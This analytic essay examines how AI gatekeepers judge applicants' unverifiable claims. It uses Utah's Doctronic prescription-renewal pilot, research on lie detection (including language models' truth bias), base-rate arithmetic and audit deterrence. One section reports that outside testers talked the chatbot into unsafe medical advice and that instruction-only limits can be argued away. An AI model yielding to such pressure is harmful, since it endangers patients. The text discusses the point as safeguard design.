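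The drug list has about 190 entries, mostly long-term medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It contains no controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

The agent therefore checks whether the patient already has a prescription but mostly believes what he says about his health. Surescripts might show a drug he forgot to mention, but not that he has been dizzy. This makes sense if the cheap-talk argument is right, because few people would lie to get a cholesterol pill they didn't need. But patients do have one motive to leave things out. Reporting a new symptom may mean waiting for a doctor, so a patient may decide it isn't worth mentioning.

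Supervision by doctors is supposed to loosen in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that in the middle phase the company checks only a 10 percent sample. That would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires, but the state's own letters describe a clinician reviewing prescriptions soon after they are issued.

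#### The five-month results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91 percent of those. It passed the other 28 percent to a physician, and physicians called 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows.

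| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case on | 193 | 87 | 280 |

About 9 percent of all requests (0.28 × 0.31) therefore went to a doctor who thought the referral was unnecessary. According to the state's data sheet, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), these patients got a telehealth appointment with a human. They lost time, and some may have given up, but these were not false denials in the full sense because nobody had finally refused them.

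In the 65 cases in the top row, the physician wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and often disagreed with the first, which brought the share of the AI's recommendations approved by at least one physician to 97 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the AI's agreement with physicians, because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Still, it suggests that doctors would have disagreed with each other about many of these cases.

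Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and the sample was small. If the first phase kept to its limit of 250 patients, the percentages could easily be several points off. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since started an independent review.

We also learn very little about lying from the results. The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hid a side effect, the AI and the physician worked from the same false answer and would probably have agreed. To find out how often patients do this, someone would have to examine a sample of them or compare their answers with full medical records.

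#### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that a renewal is itself a medical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

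The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to ask about the same things a doctor would, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. These points answered the demand for an immediate halt better than they answered the underlying objection, because the pilot is meant to remove the prior physician approval that made it safe in April.

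The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a more specific example. He said the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. A pharmacy record would show that such a patient had collected his pills on time, but not that he had developed an ulcer.

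The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely accepted this point about records in its May memorandum. A full medical record can contain test results, hospital notes and a doctor's suspicion that a patient is passing drugs on, while Surescripts holds only a list of what pharmacies dispensed. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or arrange a video visit with a doctor before any renewal. It decided instead that the company should encourage patients to do one or the other, and should record the reasons of any who declined.

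The memorandum argues partly that ordinary practice is no stricter. Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review. But it also concedes that a text chat cannot replace a pharmacist or an emergency doctor seeing the patient in person, and that an up-to-date record matters most for long-term illness.

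The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and tightening the rules for certain blood thinners. Patients on those blood thinners would answer set questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at around 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. Of these requirements, only the questions rely on the patient's honesty. Undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, better access to records and clearer terms on liability.

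Other doctors remained uneasy. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a critique that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a visit, where they may find problems unrelated to the drug. Renewing a prescription without a visit would remove that opportunity, however carefully the paperwork was checked.

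About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state and the board had formed a joint working group. In October the state expanded the wider experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic alongside pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots range from renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that one lets an AI issue first-time acne prescriptions, with doctors reviewing every case. A first prescription has no old bottle or pharmacy record behind it, so the state is giving up the check that Doctronic's procedure depends on and relying on the reviewing doctor instead.

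### Limits outside the conversation

Outside testers got Doctronic's chatbot to give unsafe medical advice. The state and the company replied that limits outside the conversation prevent such an exchange from leading the system to dispense a controlled drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and "hard stops" block controlled drugs.

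The idea behind the reply is sound. A user may be able to talk a language model out of a rule that exists only in its instructions, but engineers can put the same rule into ordinary software between the model and the pharmacy. When the model proposes a renewal, the software compares the drug with the approved list and rejects anything that isn't on it. Nothing the patient types changes the list. A bank could do the same by letting an agent recommend a loan while the payment system blocks any amount above what the borrower's recorded income supports.

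Controlled drugs also have safeguards that Doctronic doesn't run. Federal law requires anyone who prescribes them to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and pharmacists have their own duty to refuse prescriptions that look improper.

If the block works as described, a clever liar can't use this agent to get opioids. He might still get a drug that is on the list but no longer safe for him, because a limit based only on the drug's name won't stop a user who falsely says he has had no bleeding. The block also doesn't make the chatbot's advice safe, since bad advice can hurt someone who never receives a prescription. The state's assurance is about typical users, so it offers little reassurance about dishonest ones.

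The phrase "hard stop" can also cover limits of quite different strength. In Utah's other renewal pilot, run by Legion, the AI may not prescribe controlled drugs or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce also lists hard stops that send a patient to a human if the AI detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Software can enforce the ban on certain drugs without asking the patient anything. The other stops work only if the patient reveals the problem, so they depend on the self-report that the agent cannot confirm. (How often agents give way under pressure, when only their instructions hold them back, is the subject of a later section.)

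A limit that stops every liar also stops the honest applicants who fall outside it. Utah's pilot never wrongly grants opioids because it refuses them to everyone, including the patient whose back pain really is eight out of ten. That is a reasonable choice for a trial of routine renewals, and he can still go to his surgeon. It would be much less reasonable if he had no one else to ask.

### Forged, missing and nonexistent records

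An agent that grants only what documents support gives applicants a reason to forge documents. Image generators have made this easier. AppZen, a company that checks employees' expense claims, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it caught that September, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen sells software that detects such fakes, and its figure covers only expense claims, but payslips and utility bills are not obviously harder to fake.

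The best protection is to get the record from whoever made it. In Utah's procedure, a patient controls the photograph of his pill bottle but not the pharmacy's entry in Surescripts. Similarly, the borrower can authorise the tax authority to send a copy of her return directly to the lender, which then doesn't need to inspect a printout for tampering. As forgery gets easier, a document supplied by the applicant becomes more like another self-report, and checkers rely more on data the applicant never handles.

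The third party may be lying too. An employer can agree to report a low wage and pay the rest in cash. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that such deals are hard to sustain in large firms, because many people know about the deal and any of them could report it. The claimant's cousin, who is also her landlord, faces no such risk, so his letter is an outside source only in a formal sense.

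Getting records directly from the institutions that made them doesn't help honest people who have no records. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. This was a main reason the pilot did not require full medical records, because requiring them would have excluded many of the people it was most likely to help. The later discussion of wrongful suspicion covers who people without records tend to be and how often gatekeepers exclude them.

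The most serious difficulty is that nobody holds a record of some facts. If a gatekeeper grants only what can be checked, it must refuse every request that depends on a fact for which no evidence can exist. It can soften this by substituting something it can observe, such as how far a patient walks or how much stock a borrower buys. But each substitute measures something slightly different from the fact that matters. A stoical patient may walk well in severe pain, and a borrower may buy stock that she never sells.

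Federal rules for SNAP, the American food benefits programme, require agencies to verify a claimant's identity and income. Agencies have to seek proof of who lives and eats in the household only if the claimant's statement about it is questionable. If she has no documents, they can ask someone outside the household, such as a landlord or neighbour. Agencies can therefore take most claimants at their word when they say they live alone, including those who could never have proved it. But a caseworker has to use the claimant's answers to decide which statements are questionable, before seeing any proof.

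## The case for judging who is lying

Some people think an AI agent should judge whether each applicant is lying, as a caseworker starts to do when she doubts a claimant's account of their household. Where no record exists to check an applicant's claim, the agent would estimate how likely a lie is from whatever signs of deceit it has, and decide on that basis.

Gatekeepers have long judged who is lying. An emergency doctor forms an impression of a patient who says his back hurts, and a benefit office's fraud team picks out claims that resemble earlier false ones. An agent that instead believes every applicant will attract liars, and one that trusts only records must refuse a patient whose pain isn't in any record. Even a rough estimate of whether someone is lying might use information that both of these agents ignore.

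Gatekeepers get that information in three ways. They can look for cues in what a person says, such as how much detail he gives or whether he contradicts himself. They can study his voice or face as he speaks. Or they can ignore the statement and compute a score from records of his past behaviour, often by comparing him with people who turned out to have committed fraud. All three are called lie detection, but some work much better than others.

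### Cues in what people say

People are poor at spotting lies unaided. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from more than 24,000 judges, who got 54 percent of statements right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Software does better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from written or transcribed statements. They found 289 reports and pooled the results of 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent on data in which half the statements were lies.

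More advanced techniques have added little. Mid-sized language models, which researchers usually trained for the task, beat older statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did about one point worse than the older methods. People who code transcripts by hand, using a checklist of cues, reach about 70 percent accuracy. Loconte and colleagues think the similar results from such different methods point to a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent. But their literature searches ended in March 2025, so the language models in their sample are well behind current ones.

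A gatekeeper rarely sees equal numbers of true and false statements. In datasets where 90 percent of the statements fell into one class, the predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent someone would score by ignoring the statements and always guessing the larger class. For most gatekeepers, the larger class is true statements, so always guessing it means believing everyone.

The 74.4 percent may also overstate the software's accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had learned from, and they did this for only about a quarter of the models. In some earlier studies, models that could spot false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about what people intended to do. Fake reviews were the most common material, used in 42 percent of the reports, and writing one is rather different from overstating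 a business's takings to get a loan.

Better questions might help more than better software. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which interviewers made lying more mentally demanding, and accuracy at detecting lies rose to 71 percent, from 56 percent in ordinary interviews. An AI agent could put well-designed questions to every applicant at almost no cost, whereas no benefit office could afford to have trained interviewers do so. The most helpful questions would draw out details the agent could check, such as the claimant mentioning a neighbour who visits every day. But this is a way of finding evidence, so it wouldn't help with the patient, who has none to offer about tonight's pain.

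### How researchers know what was a lie

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers must know which statements were lies. This knowledge, called the ground truth, is often weak. Only 12 percent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that someone could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. In 38 percent, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be honest, then assumed they complied. In another 26 percent, they inferred who was lying from indirect signs, including other people's opinions.

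A widely used set of courtroom videos shows the trouble with inference. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) explains that the makers of the set labelled statements as deceptive or truthful according to the outcome of the trial. If a jury convicted an honest defendant, they labelled his testimony as deceptive. A model trained on such labels learns partly to predict what juries believe, and recognising that this defendant was honest would count as an error.

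When a study can't verify which statements are lies, its reported accuracy can be too high or too low. Compared with studies that could verify the statements, those that relied on participants to follow instructions reported accuracy 5.7 points higher, and those that inferred lies from plausible outside signs reported accuracy 5.2 points lower. A lender therefore can't correct a vendor's accuracy figure just by subtracting a few points.

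It would also have trouble measuring accuracy on its own applicants. A fraud team knows only about the lies it has uncovered, so software trained on its files learns to find more lies of that kind and to treat the lies the team missed as honest statements. Accuracy is even harder to measure for pain. A company that advertises software that detects exaggerated pain with 90 percent accuracy must have tested it against somebody's opinion or on people told to exaggerate.

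### Why language models believe in one setting and accuse in another

An agent that talks to applicants could judge their answers as they arrive, without separate software, but early tests suggested that it would believe nearly everything. Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* that people judged 59 to 64 percent of messages to be true, while language models judged 67 to 99 percent true, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the researchers asked it to assess whether a message was honest. A lender's agent may therefore not look for lies unless the lender tells it to.

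Later models were more sceptical, though unevenly. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models that reason step by step before answering accepted an average of 59 percent as genuine, compared with 71 percent for the others. DeepSeek's reasoning model was an exception and accepted far more reviews than its ordinary one. OpenAI's o3 did best, correctly identifying 75 percent of the fakes and 74 percent of the genuine reviews when the prompt raised the possibility of deception.

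Even that result may overestimate accuracy. The genuine reviews came from travel websites and the fake ones from paid writers, so a model can do well by detecting differences between the two sources that have nothing to do with lying. Loconte and colleagues give the same warning about results on these reviews.

In other settings, a model can be heavily biased towards judging that people are lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, ran 12 studies in which an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged recordings of people telling the truth or lying. It did best when people described their feelings about friends, where it was correct 57.5 percent of the time and believed 72 percent of them. But when interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. Higley (2025), in *Can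 AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the studies the model identified 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths.

A model like that looks accurate if one counts only the liars. If 5 percent of applicants lied, it would judge 23 percent of all applicants correctly (0.05 × 0.858 + 0.95 × 0.195), because it would accuse four out of five honest people. Markowitz and Levine saw a similar drop. On interviews where human judges get more than 70 percent right, the model did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when they used a realistic proportion of liars.

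The model's judgment probably depended more on the situation than on the speaker. Few people have a reason to lie in a chat about friends. Someone answering questions about cheating is already under suspicion, and much of a model's training text about interrogations concerns guilty people. Honest students and cheats both deny cheating, often in similar words, so the setting may determine the model's judgment.

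So the design of the conversation could change what a gatekeeper grants each applicant. An agent set up as a friendly loan assistant might believe the market trader's figures, while the same model set up as a fraud investigator might reject the same figures.

#### Tests on models from 2026

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, repeated the exercise with four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements drawn from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating. Each model applied the principles of seven theories of deception to every statement, once with passages from the relevant research to consult and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

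The models' overall accuracy was 54.6 percent, about the same as people's, and consulting the research did not improve or reduce it. Accuracy varied only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent with the choice of theory, but the share of statements the models believed varied much more. They believed 88 percent under truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume honesty, and 32 percent under an approach that treats a lack of checkable detail as a sign of lying.

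So the instructions largely determined how many people the models accused and hardly affected whether they accused the right ones. If a benefit office tells its agent to be more suspicious, the agent will probably make more accusations, but not necessarily a larger share of correct ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most inclined to believe applicants. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better, particularly at noticing that two answers conflict or that a claimed income is implausible for a stall of that size. It is harder to see how they could tell an honest patient from a dishonest one when both say "eight", because their words are the same. The same problem will arise more often with borrowers and claimants if more of them have AI assistants write their statements.

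### Voices and faces

Without special training, models that take in sound or video as well as text did no better than guessing at detecting lies, though liars may speak or look different from people telling the truth. Miah and colleagues tested the models on recordings of volunteers who described people they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The audio and video models scored between 49 and 53 percent.

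Some results on the courtroom videos looked much better. A conventional video classifier, trained on part of the set and tested on the rest, got 82 percent right. The same type of classifier got only 54 percent right on the volunteers' recordings. Real defendants have more at stake and may show more strain. But there are only 121 courtroom clips, and their labels depend on verdicts, so the classifier may have learned to detect something other than lying. The labels on the volunteers' recordings are more reliable because the researchers assigned each person to lie or tell the truth.

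In 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began trying software that analysed benefit claimants' voices for supposed signs of stress. A number of local councils used it on calls while staff asked claimants about their circumstances. Callers rated high risk had to provide more evidence, and the others got through faster. Harrow, the London council that went first, reported early savings. The savings don't prove that the software found liars, because honest people also give up when an office asks for more paperwork. In 2010 the department concluded that it could not show the technology worked effectively and consistently on benefit claims, and did not adopt it.

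Unlike the British trials, a study in an Oklahoma jail had a way to find out who had lied. In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse and colleagues (2007) asked more than 300 people who had just been arrested about their recent drug use. They ran two voice-analysis programs on the answers, then compared the answers with urine tests. The programs caught about 15 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged about 8.5 percent of the honest answers.

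The researchers also noticed that only about 14 percent of those arrested had lied, compared with 40 percent in an earlier study that used no voice analysis. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but people may well lie less when they think a machine will catch them, even if it can't. A benefit office could be tempted to keep a useless detector for that reason. But the deterrent would depend on claimants never finding out how rarely the detector works, and the office would meanwhile be acting on false alarms.

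### What doctors notice

Doctors seldom recognise a false patient, even though they have more to go on than a recording. They can examine the patient, ask follow-up questions and draw on years of similar cases. Jung and Reidenberg (2007), in *Physicians Being Deceived*, reviewed studies in which trained actors visited doctors unannounced and described invented complaints. The doctors detected roughly one actor in ten, and sometimes took real patients for actors. Actors with a prepared story aren't typical of people who want drugs, but the studies show that when a doctor notices nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the patient is honest.

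To study what makes doctors suspicious, Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017), in *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, showed 192 primary care doctors a video of an actor with symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica, a common form of nerve pain. Half of the doctors saw the patient ask for the opioid oxycodone by name, and the other half saw the patient ask only for help with the pain. Of the doctors who heard the drug's name, 21 percent listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3 percent of the others. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of this diagnosis were 8.1 times as high when the patient named the drug. There were only 23 such diagnoses, so the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 2 and 31.

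The doctors' suspicion had little effect on what they prescribed. Those who listed drug-seeking were about as likely to prescribe an opioid as those who did not (61 and 60 percent). Naming the drug made patients more likely to get it. Of the doctors who heard the request, 20 percent would have prescribed oxycodone, compared with 1 percent of the rest. In interviews, 52 of 95 doctors who had heard the request brought up drug-seeking, but only two concluded that it was the most likely explanation. Most of the others said that the patient seemed truthful and that the story made sense.

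That is partly sensible, because some doctors said they would supply a few days' medicine while they ordered tests, so they did not have to decide whether the patient was honest. But the actor studies give reason to doubt judgments like "the story fits". The doctors were also judging symptoms that were the same in every video.

*Clinician impression versus prescription drug monitoring program criteria* (Weiner and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to a proper test, because it compared emergency clinicians' suspicions with records. In two hospitals, 38 clinicians recorded how likely they thought drug-seeking was during 544 visits for back pain, dental pain or headache, then looked each patient up in the state's prescription database. The researchers counted patients as drug-seeking if they had received at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four prescribers in the previous year.

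By that measure, the clinicians flagged 63 percent of drug-seekers and did not flag 73 percent of the other patients. When they suspected someone, they were right 41 percent of the time. These figures imply that about 23 percent of the patients met the definition, far more than most gatekeepers would expect. If only 5 percent had met it, clinicians who flagged drug-seekers and other patients at the same rates would have been right in one of every nine suspicions.

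After seeing the records, the clinicians changed their plans in about 10 percent of cases. Sixteen patients lost an opioid prescription the clinician had intended to write, but 35 gained one the clinician had not planned. The records helped more than twice as many patients as they stopped. A gatekeeper that relies on instinct can easily miss this benefit, because the honest patients it turns away seldom come back to prove it wrong.

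Bishara, in *Clinical impression not reliable in identifying drug-seeking behavior*, notes that the findings depend on whether the definition of drug-seeking, four prescriptions from four prescribers, really identifies misuse. It could include an honest patient with bad teeth and no regular dentist, and it would miss a patient who lies to one doctor all year. Some of the clinicians' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments that the records could not confirm.

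Still, the two studies suggest that doctors may read too much into a patient's request for a drug by name. Such requests were associated with about 1.9 times the odds of meeting the drug-seeking definition in the emergency departments, but they raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold in the videos. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies covered different doctors and different outcomes, and the eightfold figure is imprecise. Patients may also ask for a drug by name for an innocent reason, because they remember what worked last time.

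### Scores built from past behaviour

Prescription databases can be used to score patients as well as to correct a doctor's impression. Bamboo Health sells software called NarxCare that does this. Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* describes separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, each supposed to show a patient's risk of misusing that type of drug, and another score for the risk of a fatal overdose. Doctors in more than 45 states can see the scores in a patient's file, sometimes beside height, weight and allergies. Pharmacists at Walmart and Sam's Club see them too.

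Bamboo Health has not disclosed exactly how it calculates the scores. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (2026) tried to approximate the overdose score from the company's documentation, using features such as total opioid dose, the number of prescribers and how often a patient switched pharmacies. Its models were trained to predict either treatment for opioid addiction or medical harm related to opioids.

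Neither of those outcomes is lying. The patient six weeks out from surgery may have had prescriptions from his surgeon, a hospital doctor and a colleague covering for the surgeon. All three would raise his prescriber count, whether or not his back hurts tonight. Someone asking for opioids for the first time in order to sell them would have a clean history. A high score may be a good reason for a doctor to discuss overdose with a patient, but it is weak evidence about whether he is telling the truth.

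The scores may not add much to the records they are based on. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023) found three public studies of the overdose score, all with small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related outcomes to some extent, about as well as simpler "red flag" rules. Nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses or deaths, although 44 of the 54 American prescription-monitoring programmes reportedly used NarxCare. That year a petition asked the US Food and Drug Administration to treat the software as a medical device. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) explained that the agency might instead leave the software to the states, because it supports state-run databases.

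Software that reads more detailed records can do much better. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* describes a program that looked for opioid misuse in the notes hospital staff wrote during a patient's first 24 hours. It flagged 75 percent of the patients who misused opioids and 1 percent of those who didn't, and 61 percent of its flags were correct.

Some of the program's apparent errors were probably correct. The researchers judged it mainly against what patients told staff in a screening interview. An earlier version of the program indicated misuse in 1,081 cases where the patient's answers did not. A reviewer read those patients' charts and found misuse at least probable in 49 percent of them. The software had apparently detected many false or incomplete self-reports, which the tests of voice and wording rarely did outside a laboratory.

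It could do so because nurses and doctors had already written down relevant facts. An agent that sees only a pharmacy history and a chat transcript has no such notes. Someone who misuses opioids can also be in severe pain, so even a correct flag would not by itself be a reason to send the patient home.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a gatekeeper and 5 percent of them are lying. The gatekeeper's test has 75 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity, about as good as the best methods for judging text. It flags 375 of the 500 liars and 2,375 of the 9,500 honest applicants, so about 14 percent of the 2,750 people flagged are lying.

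If the gatekeeper refuses everyone on that list, it turns away more than six honest people for each liar it stops, and it still grants 125 liars' requests. In total, it makes 2,500 mistakes, five times as many as it would make by believing everybody.

The share of correct flags depends on how much more often the test flags liars than honest applicants. Here it flags liars three times as often (75 percent against 25). Since honest applicants outnumber liars by 19 to one, a test must flag liars more than 19 times as often as honest applicants for most of its flags to be right. To meet that standard, a test that catches 75 percent of liars could wrongly flag no more than about 4 percent of honest applicants. The next table applies the same calculation to some of the results above.

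| Who or what judges | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Ratio | Flags correct if 5 percent lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models (2026) | 46% | 37% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Voice analysis in the jail | 15% | 8.5% | 1.8 | 8% |
| Emergency clinicians | 63% | 27% | 2.3 | 11% |
| The test in the example | 75% | 25% | 3 | 14% |
| Hospital-notes software | 75% | 1% | 75 | 80% |

The rates for the language models are calculated from their overall accuracy and the share of statements they believed. "Liars" is a loose heading, because the emergency clinicians were looking for people with many prescriptions and the hospital software was looking for people who misused opioids. Even so, only the software with detailed records passes 19, mainly because it wrongly flags very few people.

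Combining weak tests helps less when their mistakes overlap, as they usually do. If a second test with the same accuracy made its mistakes independently of the first, about 32 percent of the people flagged by both would be lying. But an honest claimant who gives vague answers because she is frightened will probably sound frightened too, so a test of her words and a test of her voice may both wrongly flag her for the same reason.

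### Choosing whom to check

A test that is too weak to justify refusing anyone can still help a gatekeeper decide whom to investigate. Suppose the agency in the example has enough staff to investigate only 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants. It will find about 50 liars if it picks at random from all applicants, and about 136 if it picks at random from those the test flagged.

A judgment about lying is best used to decide whom to investigate, provided that the investigation can settle the question. A visit to the claimant's flat or a look at the borrower's stock purchases could clear an honest person completely. The flag then takes up some of her time and may embarrass her, but she doesn't lose the benefit or the loan, as long as the agency doesn't hold up her payment while it investigates.

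What the agency tells the investigator matters. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice, and that in other experiments they made an accurate lie detector perform worse by overruling it. An investigator who hears that software has flagged a claimant may expect to find a second adult and treat a spare toothbrush as proof of one. She would do better if she knew that about 86 percent of flagged claimants are honest, or if she didn't know which of her cases the software chose.

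The agency should also check some people whom the test did not flag. Otherwise it will never learn how many liars the test misses, and its files will contain only the kinds of lies that the test already looks for. A random sample gives it the verified ground truth that most research on lie detection lacks. (How many people to check, and what to do to those caught, belongs with the case for making lies unprofitable.)

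The patient gets less from this arrangement than the other two applicants do. If the agent flags him, the most it can do is send him to a doctor, which it should do anyway if his pain is still at eight out of ten six weeks after surgery.

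## The case for making lies unprofitable

An inspector who visits a claimant's flat learns about only that claimant, but the chance of a visit affects everyone who is thinking of lying. Many economists therefore argue that a gatekeeper only has to make lying worth no more, on average, than telling the truth, and doesn't need to know who is lying.

### How many applicants to audit

Suppose an applicant gains G if she lies undetected. The agency audits a randomly chosen share p of applicants. If it audits her, it discovers the lie, and she loses the gain and pays a penalty F. She keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so lying is worth (1 − p)G − pF to her on average. This is positive only if p is below G / (G + F).

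If a lie would bring an applicant $2,000 and the penalty for being caught is $8,000, the threshold audit rate is 2,000 / (2,000 + 8,000), so auditing one applicant in five is enough to make the lie unprofitable.

The formula doesn't include the base rate of lying, so a one-in-five audit makes lying unprofitable whether 4 percent or 40 percent of applicants are tempted. An agency that uses a test for lying, by contrast, has to know roughly how many applicants lie before it can interpret a flag. The penalty does make a large difference to the formula's result, as the table shows for a lie worth $2,000.

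| Penalty on top of repayment | Share of applicants to audit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $500 | 80% |
| $2,000 | 50% |
| $8,000 | 20% |
| $38,000 | 5% |

If liars only have to give the money back, they lose nothing by trying, so the agency would have to check everybody. When the gain is small, even a modest penalty can make lying unprofitable with fewer checks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll with the full fee, catching one evader in 21 removes the average profit.

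Das and colleagues study agencies and lenders that receive several kinds of claim, some worth more than others. A liar picks the false claim that pays best after allowing for the risk of an audit, so an agency that audits only the largest claims will push liars towards the next largest. It should spread its audits so that no false claim has a higher expected payoff than the others. With a penalty of $8,000, a claim worth $1,000 needs an audit rate of 11 percent, and one worth $2,000 needs a rate of 20 percent.

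In their model, with very many applicants, an agency that adjusts its audit rates to the mix of claims does no better than one that announces fixed rates in advance. This is relevant to AI agents, which could easily adjust audit rates every day as claims come in.

Audits do have to continue at those rates. Suppose an audit costs $300 and exposing a liar brings in $10,000, counting the recovered money and the penalty. Audits then pay for themselves only if more than 3 percent of the people audited are lying. Once audits have deterred most liars, an agency that looks only at the money recovered will consider them a waste and cut them, and lying will become profitable again.

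### When the penalty does not deter

The formula works only if the agency can collect the penalty. Someone who lies about her household to get help with food probably doesn't have $8,000. If the agency can collect only $500 from her, it needs to audit 80 percent of applicants like her.

Benefit agencies often exclude people instead of fining them. The first time someone deliberately breaks its rules, SNAP bars them for a year. The second ban lasts two years, and the third is permanent. A ban is a heavy penalty for a claimant whose partner later moves out, because she would otherwise have qualified from then on. Someone who will never qualify honestly loses only the chance to lie again.

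Desperate applicants are also harder to deter. If $2,000 this week would save the claimant from eviction, it may matter to her as much as $20,000 would at another time. The audit rate needed to deter her would then be 20,000 / 28,000, or about 71 percent, and higher if she gives little weight to a penalty that might arrive next year.

Other applicants misjudge the odds of an audit. An applicant who believes that the agency audits one applicant in 20 will think the lie is worth $1,500 on average (0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 8,000), although at the true rate of one in five it is worth nothing. An agency can correct this by telling people the true rate. In the Danish tax experiment described earlier, letters warning some taxpayers of an audit raised the income that they reported themselves, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability. An AI agent could tell every applicant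 the audit rate before asking the first question.

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on crime and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. An agency that tries to save money by auditing only 1 percent of applicants and fining liars $198,000 may therefore deter fewer lies than it would in theory. Very large penalties also do serious harm to honest people when auditors make mistakes. If an agency audits a fifth of 9,500 honest claimants and wrongly finds 2 percent of those audited guilty, it punishes 38 people who told the truth.

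Auditors also miss some lies. If an audit exposes only half of them, the agency has to audit twice as many people, or 40 percent in the original example. No audit rate would make exaggeration unprofitable for the patient, because an audit can't measure past pain. But a later pill count could make selling the pills less attractive.

Audits after the grant have another weakness, because the applicant has already had some of the benefit. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that such audits inherently limit the punishment. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) look for the best way to award a prize under this constraint. When many people apply, the best rule shortlists everyone who makes a strong claim and some of those who make weak claims, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random.

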